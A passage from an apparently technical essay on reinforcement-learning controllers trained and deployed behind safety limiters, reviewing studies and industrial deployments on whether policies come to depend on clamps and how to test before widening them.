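One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from a second one and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The limiter enforced a speed limit that fell as the two got closer, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. The table gives results for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, with a limiter that hands control to a backup controller whenever a short simulation predicts that the policy's action would lead to a violation.

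| Task | Interventions penalised in training? | Success with limiter | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking in 2D | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in 2D | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in 3D | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in 3D | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In the final pendulum tests, the limiter never intervened, so removing it could make no difference. In 3D docking with the penalty, it intervened once in 1,000 attempts. It intervened much more often in 2D docking, where most policies failed without it.

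A large drop in success when the limiter is removed shows that the results rely on the limiter, but it doesn't show whether training behind the limiter is the reason. In the same study, policies trained with no limiter and no penalty for speeding also did much worse without it, docking successfully in 73% of attempts when it was on and 27% when it was off.

Policies trained without a limiter but with a penalty for breaking the speed limit succeeded in 91% of attempts with the limiter and 93% without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward is generally more important than keeping the training runs safe, and they are probably right. This is fairly good news for plant engineers, who can read the reward formula before the trial starts.

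Dependence also varied between policies trained with the same recipe. Hamilton and colleagues report that only some of the policies in the 2D docking rows had become dependent, and they say it is a matter of chance which random seeds produce dependence. Their published averages don't show how many policies were dependent. The standard deviation of 0.47 beside the 0.34 isn't evidence of a split between policies, because any set of yes-or-no results with that average has the same standard deviation. A limiter-removal test applies only to the policy tested. If the engineers retrain the aeration policy before widening the clamp, they have to test the new version as well, even if the recipe is unchanged.

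In one training method, Hamilton and colleagues recorded the action the limiter executed, as if the policy had chosen it, instead of the action the policy requested. PPO policies trained this way on the pendulum needed about 28 interventions in 200 steps, and without the limiter they kept the pendulum within bounds for only 65 steps on average. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, did not have this problem on the same task, probably because SAC can learn from actions that came from elsewhere, while PPO is designed to learn from its own current choices. But SAC never docked the spacecraft in more than about 10% of attempts, so its docking results are weak evidence about whether policies come to depend on the limiter.

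### Does the rate of intervention predict the drop?

If it did, engineers could use the log instead of running the removal test. The study's appendix gives the average number of interventions per docking attempt, and dividing by the average length of an attempt gives a rate comparable to f. The next table lists this rate for five sets of PPO policies in 2D docking. Some sets used the backup controller, and others used a filter that makes the smallest correction it can. "Boundary" means that the backup controller takes over at a predefined boundary, and "prediction" means that it takes over when a simulated path looks unsafe.

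| Limiter in the test | Training | Steps with an intervention | Success with | Success without | Steps in violation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction | no limiter, violations penalised | 17% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Backup, prediction | limiter, interventions penalised | 18% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Backup, prediction | limiter, no penalty | 28% | 0.92 | 0.34 | 84% |
| Backup, boundary | limiter, no penalty | 69% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 67% |
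| Smallest correction | limiter, no penalty | 88% | 0.96 | 0.23 | 92% |

The first two rows have nearly the same rate of intervention but opposite outcomes. The policies in the first row hardly ever broke the speed limit without the filter, so most of the corrections had been unnecessary. This type of filter starts to correct well before the limit, and its average correction in the first row was less than an eighth the size of that in the second. A rate of 17% can therefore come from a limiter that corrects early or from a policy that would often break the limit without it.

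In the fourth row, success fell only from 0.85 to 0.83 without the limiter, but the policies exceeded the speed limit in two-thirds of their steps. An engineer who measured only success would miss how much the policies relied on the limiter. An engineer would make a similar mistake with the aeration basin by comparing electricity bills at two clamp widths but not ammonia.

An intervention rate near zero is more reassuring, but it applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next decision. Their limiter predicts the plant's state at the next decision. If that state is out of bounds, the limiter substitutes a conventional controller's action and the shortest waiting time. Each intervention reduced the training reward by 100. After training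 with SAC, the policies needed no interventions on a pendulum, a cart with a pole or a drone in a vertical plane.

A policy for the cart trained with another algorithm was almost as good, and the limiter intervened in only 0.04% of steps. Haroon and colleagues then reduced the simulated mass by 30% without retraining the policy, and the rate rose to 13.91%. The policy also had to make decisions more often, with the average wait between them 37% shorter. The limiter kept the cart stable, but a near-perfect record at the original mass would have been poor evidence about how the lighter cart would behave without it. Training on masses within 40% of the nominal value removed this sensitivity with almost no drawback.

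At the other extreme, the pendulum policy learned only the action, with the waiting time fixed. The limiter overrode 80.6% of steps, so the system in effect ran on its backup controller.

Haroon and colleagues also report results for policies trained without a limiter. These waited less between decisions than policies trained with one (0.17 seconds on the cart, against 0.31) and let the cart and the drone wander further. This gives a reason to train with a limiter, but because the comparison involves two different sets of policies, it can't show what a policy trained with a limiter would do if the limiter were removed.

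### The same clean record at every stage of training

Gadipudi and colleagues provide the most striking evidence that a filtered record can hide a bad policy. In their hardest simulated scene, three disc-shaped robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side between four obstacles. A central filter corrects the robots' actions throughout training. In one set of runs, the researchers paused training every 10,000 steps and tested the current policy for 50 episodes with the filter off. The robots collided in almost every episode early in training and in about 5% by the end. The filtered training runs had no collisions at any point, so the outcome log was equally clean for the worst and best versions of the policy.

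They then compared training methods, using robots that sense only their surroundings and are controlled through acceleration. The figures come from three seeds with 100 episodes each, all run without the filter. The last column shows results for the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles, a setting not used in training.

| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots that reached their goal | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
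|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on the raw requests | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

The SAC policy reached every goal but hit something in nearly every episode. Action aliasing partly explains the collisions, because dangerous requests had earned as much reward as safe ones during training. Learning only from executed actions avoids most of this problem. Gadipudi and colleagues used an algorithm suited to such data, so the result doesn't conflict with the failure of PPO on the pendulum.

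The remaining 8% has a second cause, which matters more for a clamped plant. The filter had prevented every collision, so the training data contained few near-collisions. A policy that drifted into one after the filter was removed had no experience of getting out. With 16 robots, near-collisions were very common, and every episode ended in a collision. The log of the clamped aeration basin has the same kind of gap.

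Their remedy, *distillation*, fills the gap without risk to the robots. The software generates states in which a robot is moving towards a nearby obstacle, wall or other robot. It then calculates what the filter would do and trains the policy to copy it. This works because the filter contains a model of the hazard, but the aeration clamp has no such model. The clamp reduces any high request to 10,200 cubic metres an hour, however strange the reading, so the policy has nothing to learn from it.

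By the rule of three, the table's zero collisions in 300 episodes are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 1%. Policies that could see the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes in the same setting, because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles where the others waited. When Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight of the distillation in training, tests with three robots had no collisions at any weight, but the collision rate with 16 robots ranged from 1.3% to 36%. Even a test without the limiter can therefore fail to separate good policies from bad ones if it uses only familiar conditions.

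They also flew real drones without a filter, up to five at a time. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles, and the policy's commands brought them into contact. These flights are limited evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar physics, because each drone followed a path computed with the same equations of motion as in training.

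### When the size of an excess does set a bound

The size of a request beyond a fixed clamp is a poor guide to where the plant will settle. With a filter tied to a hazard, the size can be more useful, and Gadipudi and colleagues derive a bound from it. Take the velocity-steered robot, whose approach speed may be at most 3h, and suppose that the policy without the filter exceeds this by up to v at every step:

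1. The robot approaches the obstacle no faster than 3h + v.
2. Inside the safety margin h is negative, so this speed falls as the robot goes deeper.
3. It reaches zero at h = −v/3, and the robot can't get any further.

An excess of up to 0.15 m/s therefore takes the robot at most 5 centimetres into the margin. The margin around obstacles is 7.5 centimetres, so the robot won't touch an obstacle as long as the excess stays below 0.225 m/s. Small errors don't add up, because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer. In their simulations with velocity-steered robots, each of the 724 collisions followed a run of excesses large enough to use up the margin.

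The condition applies to the run without the filter. Excesses logged with the filter on come from states the filter allowed, and they may be much smaller than those after it is removed. The robot must also respond immediately to its commanded velocity. For robots steered by acceleration, the bound has an extra term for the length of the time step. This term can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests for those robots.

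An aeration basin responds over hours, so this bound wouldn't transfer to it directly. The calculation also can't be done for a fixed clamp, because the ±2% is a share of the baseline airflow and has no fixed relation to the oxygen limit. A request 3% beyond the clamp could be harmless or harmful, depending on the state of the basin.

### Is dependence a problem if the limiter stays?

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) accept that a policy may come to depend on its filter, but argue that this is not a problem if the filter remains in use. They would judge the policy and filter together, since both will fly the drone, and they see it as an advantage if the policy learns to work with the filter.

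Their experiments support this as far as it goes. They trained PPO policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure itself, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. Some policies trained behind a filter, with a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, and others trained without one. The score measures how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250:

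| Training | Score with filter | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty for violations (weight 0.1) | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

None of the policies broke a limit while the filter was on. Those trained without it scored lower when it was added, because they kept choosing actions that it had to correct. The policy that scored best with the filter had been trained with it. Training with the filter made a larger difference on a real drone, where those policies scored 316 out of 375 points, compared with 264 for policies trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations. Policies trained with only the penalty scored 312, so most of that gain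 was possible without the filter.

An engineer who will never remove the filter should therefore choose a correction penalty of 1. But that policy loses 85% of its score without the filter, and this can't be seen from its filtered score. With a penalty of 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, and only 3.4 points (1.6%) below the filtered score at a penalty of 1. That seems a small loss to accept for anyone who might loosen the limits later.

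Training with penalties does not fully replace the filter. For the policy trained with a penalty of 10, the standard deviation of the scores was 50 without the filter and 14 with it, so some unfiltered flights must have gone badly. Every policy in the study broke the limits at least sometimes when the filter was off, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn against removing the filter even after training with penalties.

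A penalty that works for one task may also fail on another. Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues that penalises both interventions and movement towards a hazard so that the policy can later run without its filter. Without the filter, the policy collided in 2.7% of episodes when it controlled a single robot steered by acceleration and sensing only its surroundings, but in 44% with three robots and four obstacles. With three robots, it seldom reached its goals even with the filter on, probably because every route went near a hazard. Gadipudi and colleagues were testing a rival method and chose the size of its penalty from runs with only one seed, so Yang and colleagues might have got better results.

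The argument that dependence is harmless holds only if the limits stay as they are, and the managers plan to widen them. If the aeration policy depends on the ±2% clamp, each stage of widening removes some of what it depends on. The managers would be like an engineer who chose the penalty of 1 for its score with the filter in place and then started to loosen the filter.

Part of the managers' argument holds if they use two limiters. Suppose a separate rule reduces the airflow whenever dissolved oxygen gets close to its limit of 3.0 milligrams per litre, and stays in force at every clamp width. Dependence on the oxygen rule would then be acceptable in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' sense, because nobody plans to loosen it, but dependence on the clamp would still be a problem. The log should count the two separately, because a policy that often reaches the clamp at ±2% may often trigger the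 oxygen rule instead at ±5%. In that case f for the clamp alone would fall, which would look like progress.

Such a rule depends on the accuracy of its sensor and its model. If the oxygen probe reads too low, the rule acts too late. If the rule predicts the effect of extra air from data collected inside the ±2% clamp, it may underestimate how fast the oxygen rises further out. Haroon and colleagues had a similar problem with a drone simulated in three dimensions, where the guarantee for their backup controller no longer held at the shortest waiting time they had chosen. The trained policy never triggered the limiter in their tests, even with the mass changed by 30%. That is a good sign for the policy, but it also means the backup was never tested.

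Engineers could also retrain the policy with the wider clamp in place before each stage, so that it learns to work within the limits it will have. The new policy would have no record of its own at any clamp width. Its predecessor's clean months would be weak support for it, because results can vary so much between seeds.

### Replaying the policy in a simulator

A process plant can't simply switch off its clamps to see what happens, but a simulator of the plant can. Feeding recorded readings to the policy is not enough, because the readings would have been different with more air. The simulator has to calculate the new readings, pass them to the policy and carry on from there. For the aeration basin, a sensible order would be:

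1. Freeze the policy and run it in the simulator behind the ±2% clamp, with the month's recorded sewage load.
2. Compare the result with the real log. The simulated f should be near 60%, with nearly all of it at the upper clamp, and the oxygen and ammonia should follow the measured values.
3. Run the same month at ±5%, at ±10% and with no clamp.
4. Start further runs from states that the clamped basin never reached, such as high oxygen with hardly any ammonia, and under storms heavier than any in the log.

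If the second step gives a simulated f of 20%, the simulator or its inputs are wrong, and there is little point in going on. A match shows only that the simulator is about right between 9,800 and 10,200 cubic metres an hour. Simulators that match in that range could still give different results at 10,500.

Take two of them. In both, the highest oxygen reading at +2% is 2.4 mg/L, and each further 1% of air adds 0.1 up to +3%. In simulator A it goes on adding 0.1. In simulator B the ammonia runs out at +3%, and each further 1% adds 0.4:

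| Airflow above baseline | Oxygen in simulator A (mg/L) | Oxygen in simulator B (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The managers can't determine from the real log whether A or B is right. At +5%, A stays below the limit of 3.0 and B exceeds it. If the managers ran the replay in A alone, they would approve the step, and their approval would depend entirely on the assumption that the slope stays at 0.1.

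The managers can still learn something about the policy by running it in both simulators. In B, the oxygen reaches 3.0 at +4.25%. A sound policy would respond to the rising oxygen and stop raising its airflow request before that point, while a policy that always pushes upwards would go straight to the clamp. If the policy behaves sensibly in both simulators, the managers have less need to know which one resembles the basin. If it fails in B, they know which property of the basin to investigate. The lighter cart shows how much changing one number in a simulation can matter.

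A replay in the simulator that trained the policy is weaker evidence, because training has fitted the policy to that simulator's errors. A second simulator, built by other people or on different equations, is a harder test, and so is a set of versions of the first that vary the oxygen transfer, the bacterial activity and the point where the ammonia runs out within plausible limits. The plant's older records may narrow those limits. If the operators ran the basin at 10,500 for a few weeks before the plant had the learned controller, the records from those weeks contain the readings that the clamped month lacks.

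The two simulators can also help to choose the next step. Both predict the same reading at +3%, so a stage there would be safe in both but would not show which is right. At +5%, one of them predicts a reading over the limit. At +4%, both predictions are below the limit of 3.0 mg/L, and they differ by 0.3, which is more than the probe error of 0.2 assumed earlier. The margin in B is only 0.1, so +4% should be tried in a short window with an operator watching. A reading near 2.6 would be evidence against B, and one near 2.9 would be a reason for the managers to stop before +5%.

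## What plant deployments report about time at the limits

The managers of the invented basin can work out f because they logged the raw requests, but readers of published trials usually lack the data to do so. Companies that put learned controllers into real plants publish savings, running times and the absence of trouble, but seldom the limits or how often the controller reached them.

### A distillation column in Japan

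At the ENEOS Materials butadiene plant, the policy sets two valves on a distillation column to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Before the first closed-loop trial, engineers checked the policy against past operating data and then against live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they used the live data to check whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions.

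For the six-month advice stage, the closest measure to f would be the share of recommendations that operators changed or refused, but Yokogawa doesn't report it.

The closed-loop trial ran for 840 hours (35 days), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeovers and no off-specification product during the trial. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with one event about every 12 days. The number of takeovers also depends on how readily operators intervene. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the trial from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it could operate the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it on, so the count of takeovers doesn't reflect their concerns.

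Those calls are also weak evidence that the plant's "rule-based limits" left the policy some room, since a policy pinned at its limits for five weeks would hardly have surprised anyone.

The staff say the policy keeps the column's liquid level in a band of ±5% around the target, which they would like to tighten to ±2%. This band is not a clamp. The limits on the two valves are unpublished.

The 35 clean days came from an earlier version of the policy. A revised version began running in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa had modified it using ENEOS's data analyses and information on how the AI had behaved, so someone did study the first version's behaviour in detail. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. The best-known result, about 40% less steam than under manual control, comes from the year after the first trial, when the policy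 handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. Control Global now reports more than four years in total without model-related problems.

Four years is a much better record than 35 days, and it is good evidence that this column runs well with its current limits. But it doesn't show whether wider valve limits would save more steam or be safe.

### Google's data centres

Google's learned system also began by recommending cooling settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) attributes savings of around 40% in the cooling systems to this stage, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions criticism that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility.

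Google then let the system act directly. Every five minutes, it predicted the energy use of different combinations of settings and chose the best one that satisfied its safety rules. The local control system checked that choice against its own rules before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that they purposely confined the controller to a "narrower operating regime", accepting smaller energy savings, and expected to expand the boundaries as the technology matured. Savings started at 12% and reached about 30% over nine months.

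The figures of 40 and 30 may cover different sites and baselines, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how much was lost to the narrow limits.

The rise from 12% to 30% is more informative. If fixed limits hold every output in place, more training can't improve the result, because the executed actions stay the same. So if Google didn't change the limits during those nine months, the controller must have had some room to move within them at the start. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, but they also quote an operator who was impressed by how the system used winter conditions to produce colder water, so the season could explain part of the rise. They don't report the limits or how long the controller spent at them, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from learning and how much from the weather.

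A different Google team, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), worked on the fans and water valves that cool the air on a server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes both kinds of clamp. The team took the range for each fan and valve from historical data. Where no such data exist, they suggest starting with a conservative range and expanding it gradually. They also limited the change per step, because large movements may wear out the hardware.

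Lazic and colleagues compared three models trained on different data. The first used three hours of random movements inside the safe range, the second a week of normal operation, and the third three hours in which the controller always made the move it currently predicted was best. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. At similar water temperature and server load, cooling cost 3 to 12% more with the second model than with the first, although the second had 56 times as much data. With the third, it cost 18 to 31% more than with the first. The researchers explain that the existing controllers had worked in too narrow a range to support accurate predictions outside it. One day per model is a short test, but the result supports deliberately moving the airflow inside the clamp during a trial instead of waiting for more ordinary clean days.

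### Two buildings where the limits got in the way

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives far more detail about limits than the other accounts. Google and the building-controls supplier Trane tested a learned controller on the water-cooling plants of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

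The controller chose 12 settings under 59 limits on its actions. At one site, for example, each chiller's temperature setpoint had to be between 40 and 52°F. Another 24 limits applied to the plant's readings. Luo and colleagues plot how often the readings stayed within each of those 24 limits, which was about as often as under Trane's controller. They give no similar count for the 59 action limits, so readers can't tell how often the controller's settings reached those limits.

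Counting time at the limits would not have been straightforward, because this controller never produces a raw request outside them. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discards any that it expects to push a reading over its limit. From the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty. An engineer could count how often the chosen setting lay at the edge of its range, or have the software also score some forbidden combinations and record how often one of them would have been chosen.

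Luo and colleagues regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of Trane's controller by hand. Several times, Trane's controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax the limits. None of the other deployments here comes as close to widening a limit because the controller was pressing against it.

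Unlike the managers of the basin, they had records of what followed those actions. The old controller had already taken them at the plant, although the learned controller had not.

At other times the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. Control then went back to Trane's rules, which made the problem easy to notice. If one permitted action had remained, the controller would have stayed in control, with no handover to reveal the problem.

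The changes to the limits make the headline savings harder to interpret. If they happened during the three-month tests, as seems likely, then 9% and 13% are averages over several sets of limits and many versions of the controller, which retrained every day. Savings grew during one of the tests. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and autumn weather as reasons, and looser limits could be another. The researchers say the tests were too short and the conditions too variable to measure what each of their remedies contributed.

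Luo and colleagues' results include one indirect sign that a controller saves less when it has less room to act. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, which they attribute to the equipment running close to its maximum capacity and leaving the controller less to decide. A tight clamp would have the same effect in any weather, so a disappointing saving may be due more to the limits than to the policy.

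They also describe a case in which a controller would have been right to push against a limit because a sensor was faulty. The supply water was not to exceed 45°F, but the sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which gave a main reading of 45°F. If an engineer had capped the chiller's setpoint at 45°F, the controller would have pushed steadily against the cap, and the engineer might have suspected the policy instead of the sensor.

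Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count the data-centre system as reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes that it is. The survey also treats the buildings as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Water works and shorter trials

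Drinking-water plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so filters can remove it. The right dose changes with the river water. At Drayton Valley in Canada, a learned controller adjusts the dose "within operator managed guardrails", according to its vendor, RL Core, in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*. RL Core reports that chemical costs fell 13% and the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to 1, which it calls a 95% cut, though it is 92%. The saving depends on the operators' guardrail settings as well as on the controller's learned policy.

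Two papers report larger savings from other dosing systems. In *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025), coagulant use was 28% lower in 2023 than in 2021, before the system was installed. The raw water could have changed over those two years, and a comparison on alternate days, like the one in the Trane buildings, would have controlled for that. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025) reports 33.7% less coagulant use in on-site evaluations.

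Some published figures precede the trial. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, a member of RL Core's staff says a simulation for a new customer shows savings of 15% or 20% on the power bill. The staff member adds that plant data will follow in two months and that even 5% would please them.

Trials elsewhere can be very short. One real-world case in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) consisted of experiments lasting 1 to 1.5 hours. At one decision every five minutes, a controller makes 18 decisions in 1.5 hours. A trial of that length can show that the connection works and that the first moves are sensible, but it is too short for slow effects to appear.

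### One saving, two controllers

The deployments at the ENEOS column, Google's directly controlled data centres and the two Trane buildings have fairly full public accounts, but none includes the share of time the controller spent at its limits or a record of its raw requests.

| Deployment | Limits on the controller | Closed-loop trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | "rule-based", values unpublished | 35 days, then about a year with a revised policy | no takeover in the 35 days; about 40% less steam over the year |
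| Google data centres | deliberately narrow, values unpublished | nine months | savings of 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Trane buildings | 59 limits, with the ranges of 12 settings for one site | three months at each site | savings of 9% and 13% |

Three is a small sample, and these companies may well have the data internally. But a reader who has only the outcome can't distinguish between controllers that would behave very differently under wider limits.

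Take two invented dosing controllers, each with a guardrail that stops it from going more than 25% below the operators' usual dose. Controller A follows the raw water and trims the dose by anything from nothing to 24%, with an average of 13%. Controller B asks for almost no coagulant in 52% of its decisions and for the usual dose in the rest. The guardrail turns the extreme requests into cuts of 25%, and 0.52 × 25% is also 13%. Suppose that the water stayed clean under both, and that the managers now move the guardrail to 40% while the requests stay the same:

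| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with the guardrail at 25% | 13% | 13% |
| Saturated fraction | 0% | 52% |
| Saving with the guardrail at 40% | 13% | 21% |
| Decisions with a larger cut than any in the trial | none | 52% |

The wider guardrail makes no difference to A, but it raises B's headline figure to 21% and, in about half of all decisions, lets B choose a dose that nobody has tried. Until the filters clog, B's owners might take the increase as proof that widening was right.

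A trouble-free run is just as ambiguous. A reader can't tell how far the 35 days at ENEOS tested the policy without knowing the share of time spent at the valve limits, and the operators' phone calls give only a rough indication of that share.

### Opening the limits on a predictive controller

Process engineers have a routine for a similar problem. A model predictive controller, which plans its moves with a model of the plant, also takes over setpoints that operators used to choose. Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) sets out the steps for a simulated chemical plant:

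1. Before switching to automatic, check that the controller's predictions settle at the values the plant really reaches when nobody moves anything.
2. To be very cautious, temporarily set the limits on each output in a narrow band around its present value. The speed of each output can have a limit too.
3. Switch the predictive controller on while it only tracks the existing setpoints, then let the lower-level controllers accept its setpoints and check that the transition is smooth.
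4. Wait for a steady state before trying deliberate setpoint changes.

The steps include no test for when to widen the band. A short stay in the band may be enough to reveal gross mistakes, such as a controller that pushes in the wrong direction. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020) notes that an ordinary controller with this fault becomes unstable quickly, usually within minutes. A learned policy that behaves well near the usual operating point and badly elsewhere would pass such a check.

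Siemens engineers also built their plant model from data covering only small movements, then checked it against a run with much larger ones. The model predicted two of the measured quantities less accurately in that run, probably because the plant responds differently to large movements. The software therefore lets engineers repeat the simulation with the model randomly altered within the inaccuracy estimated from the data.

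With "online optimization" on, the controller looks for the best plan within the limits. With it off, the controller calculates the ideal plan without limits and then cuts off whatever exceeds them, which Siemens warns can be worse than the best permitted plan. A learned policy behind a clamp resembles the second mode. If the policy calls for more air and less chemical, and the clamp blocks the extra air, the policy may still cut the chemical as if the air had been delivered. Because one output at its limit can make the others wrong, the log should show which outputs were at their limits at the same time.

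### What engineers watch afterwards

Many plants track a controller's service factor, the share of time it is in use. An AIChE article rates a service factor below 50% as poor and 50 to 90% as non-optimal. It also recommends measuring how much the controlled quantity strays from its setpoint and how much the setpoint itself varies, since large setpoint variation may mean that operators are compensating for a weak controller.

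A learned controller stuck at a clamp does well on all three measures. It is switched on all day, and the airflow easily stays near a setpoint that hardly moves. The clamp also keeps the setpoint's variation small whatever the policy requests, since with limits of ±2% the standard deviation can't exceed 2% of the baseline.

Practitioners know that the service factor, the share of time a controller is in use, doesn't show how much time it spends at its limits. In *Model Predictive Control*, a column by McMillan and Weiner, the consultant Mark Darby observes that many predictive controllers are in use more than 90% of the time, but that how much of that time they spend at each kind of limit matters more. A controller can be at a limit on its own output, such as a valve position or the clamp on the airflow, or it can hold the plant at a limit on a reading, such as the maximum dissolved oxygen.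 Holding a reading at its limit is often profitable, because the plant is then running as close to its true constraint as it is allowed to. An output at its limit, in Darby's words, "is not producing an economic return".

That is a little too strong. The extra 2% of air in the basin may well be worth having, and a fully open valve may be in the right position. But once an output reaches its limit, the controller can't gain anything more by pushing it in that direction. Darby's figures for the aeration basin would be 60% of decisions at an output limit and none at the oxygen limit, against a service factor of 100%. He would probably conclude that the clamp was too tight. He also recommends investigating whenever a controller starts to run against a new set of limits, because the cause may be a wrongly set limit, a change in the process or a faulty instrument. That recommendation would apply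 if the basin's policy moved from the clamp to the oxygen limit after a widening.

Darby also warns that limits set too narrowly can "hide controller problems". Operators who can narrow the limits may keep a badly performing controller nominally in service for years. Some plants have responded by reducing the number of limits that operators may change. A controller that performs badly then gets switched off, which forces somebody to repair it.

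His measures were made for predictive controllers, which normally plan within their limits. For a learned policy, the raw request also shows which limit the policy is pushing against and how far past it the request goes, and it is usually easy to record. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained a controller on a laboratory water tank. Their software computes the request, clips it to what the pump can accept and feeds the difference into the next decision. Any controller that corrects itself this way already has the requested and clipped values at every step, so they only need to be saved.

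### Official guidance

The CISA recommendations described earlier, from testing away from production to keeping an audit trail, do not include checking what share of time a controller spends at its limits before giving it more authority. A controller that stays at a clamp without incident may also never cross the thresholds that trigger a return to conventional control.

Yokogawa's public accounts of the distillation trial leave out the valve limits, even though the managers who arranged it had thought more than most people about evidence of an AI's reliability. These managers, from Yokogawa and ENEOS, had served together on the committee that wrote the Japanese economy ministry's guidelines on evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety.

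## Limited-authority controllers in aircraft and insulin pumps

Test aircraft and insulin pumps are useful examples because their limited controllers have fuller published records than those in process plants. Some designs in both fields also treat a long time at a limit as a warning and respond automatically.

From 2006, NASA used the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, to test whether a neural network could help pilots fly a damaged aircraft. The main controller turned the pilot's stick movements into commands for angular acceleration, and the network added a correction in roll, pitch and yaw. The network multiplied each input by an adjustable weight and added up the results. It kept learning throughout each trial, changing the weights up to 80 times a second when the aircraft didn't respond as it should.

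Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, describes the IFCS as a "limited authority system". One set of limits bounded the network's weights, and a *floating limiter* bounded its commands before they reached the control laws.

### Why a limit on the aircraft's motion acted too late

The network ran on a single processor with no backup. The engineers worried most about a *hardover*, a faulty command that drives a control surface quickly to an extreme and holds it there. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe simulation tests of their first protection. It monitored the aircraft's motion and switched the network off when a reading passed its limit, leaving the conventional control laws to fly the aircraft.

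In a simulated pitch-up hardover, this monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit, even though the aircraft's response was unacceptable. The floating limiter acts on the network's command instead of the aircraft's motion, and kept the peak to about 2.3 g. An aeration basin protected only by an oxygen alarm has a similar weakness, because the oxygen can keep rising after the alarm sounds.

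### How the floating limiter's window moves

A fixed clamp tight enough to contain a hardover would also block the large corrections that a damaged aircraft needs. The floating limiter instead has a window that follows the command. The command can change at any speed inside the window, but the window moves slowly. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for the two edges at each time step, which amounts to this:

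upper edge = the smaller of (command + Δ) and (previous upper edge + R × time step)

lower edge = the larger of (command − Δ) and (previous lower edge − R × time step)

Δ is the distance from a steady command to either edge of the window. R is the drift rate, the fastest an edge can move outwards. The command also has a fixed range limit, because one that grew slowly enough could otherwise keep moving the window outwards indefinitely.

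Larson and colleagues list the flight settings. These are for a test in which the left stabilator, one of the two movable horizontal tail surfaces, is locked in its normal position:

| Setting | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Δ (degrees/s²) | 52 | 200 |
| Drift rate at first (degrees/s² per second) | 1 | 1 |
| Drift rate for 3 seconds after the failure | 50 | 150 |
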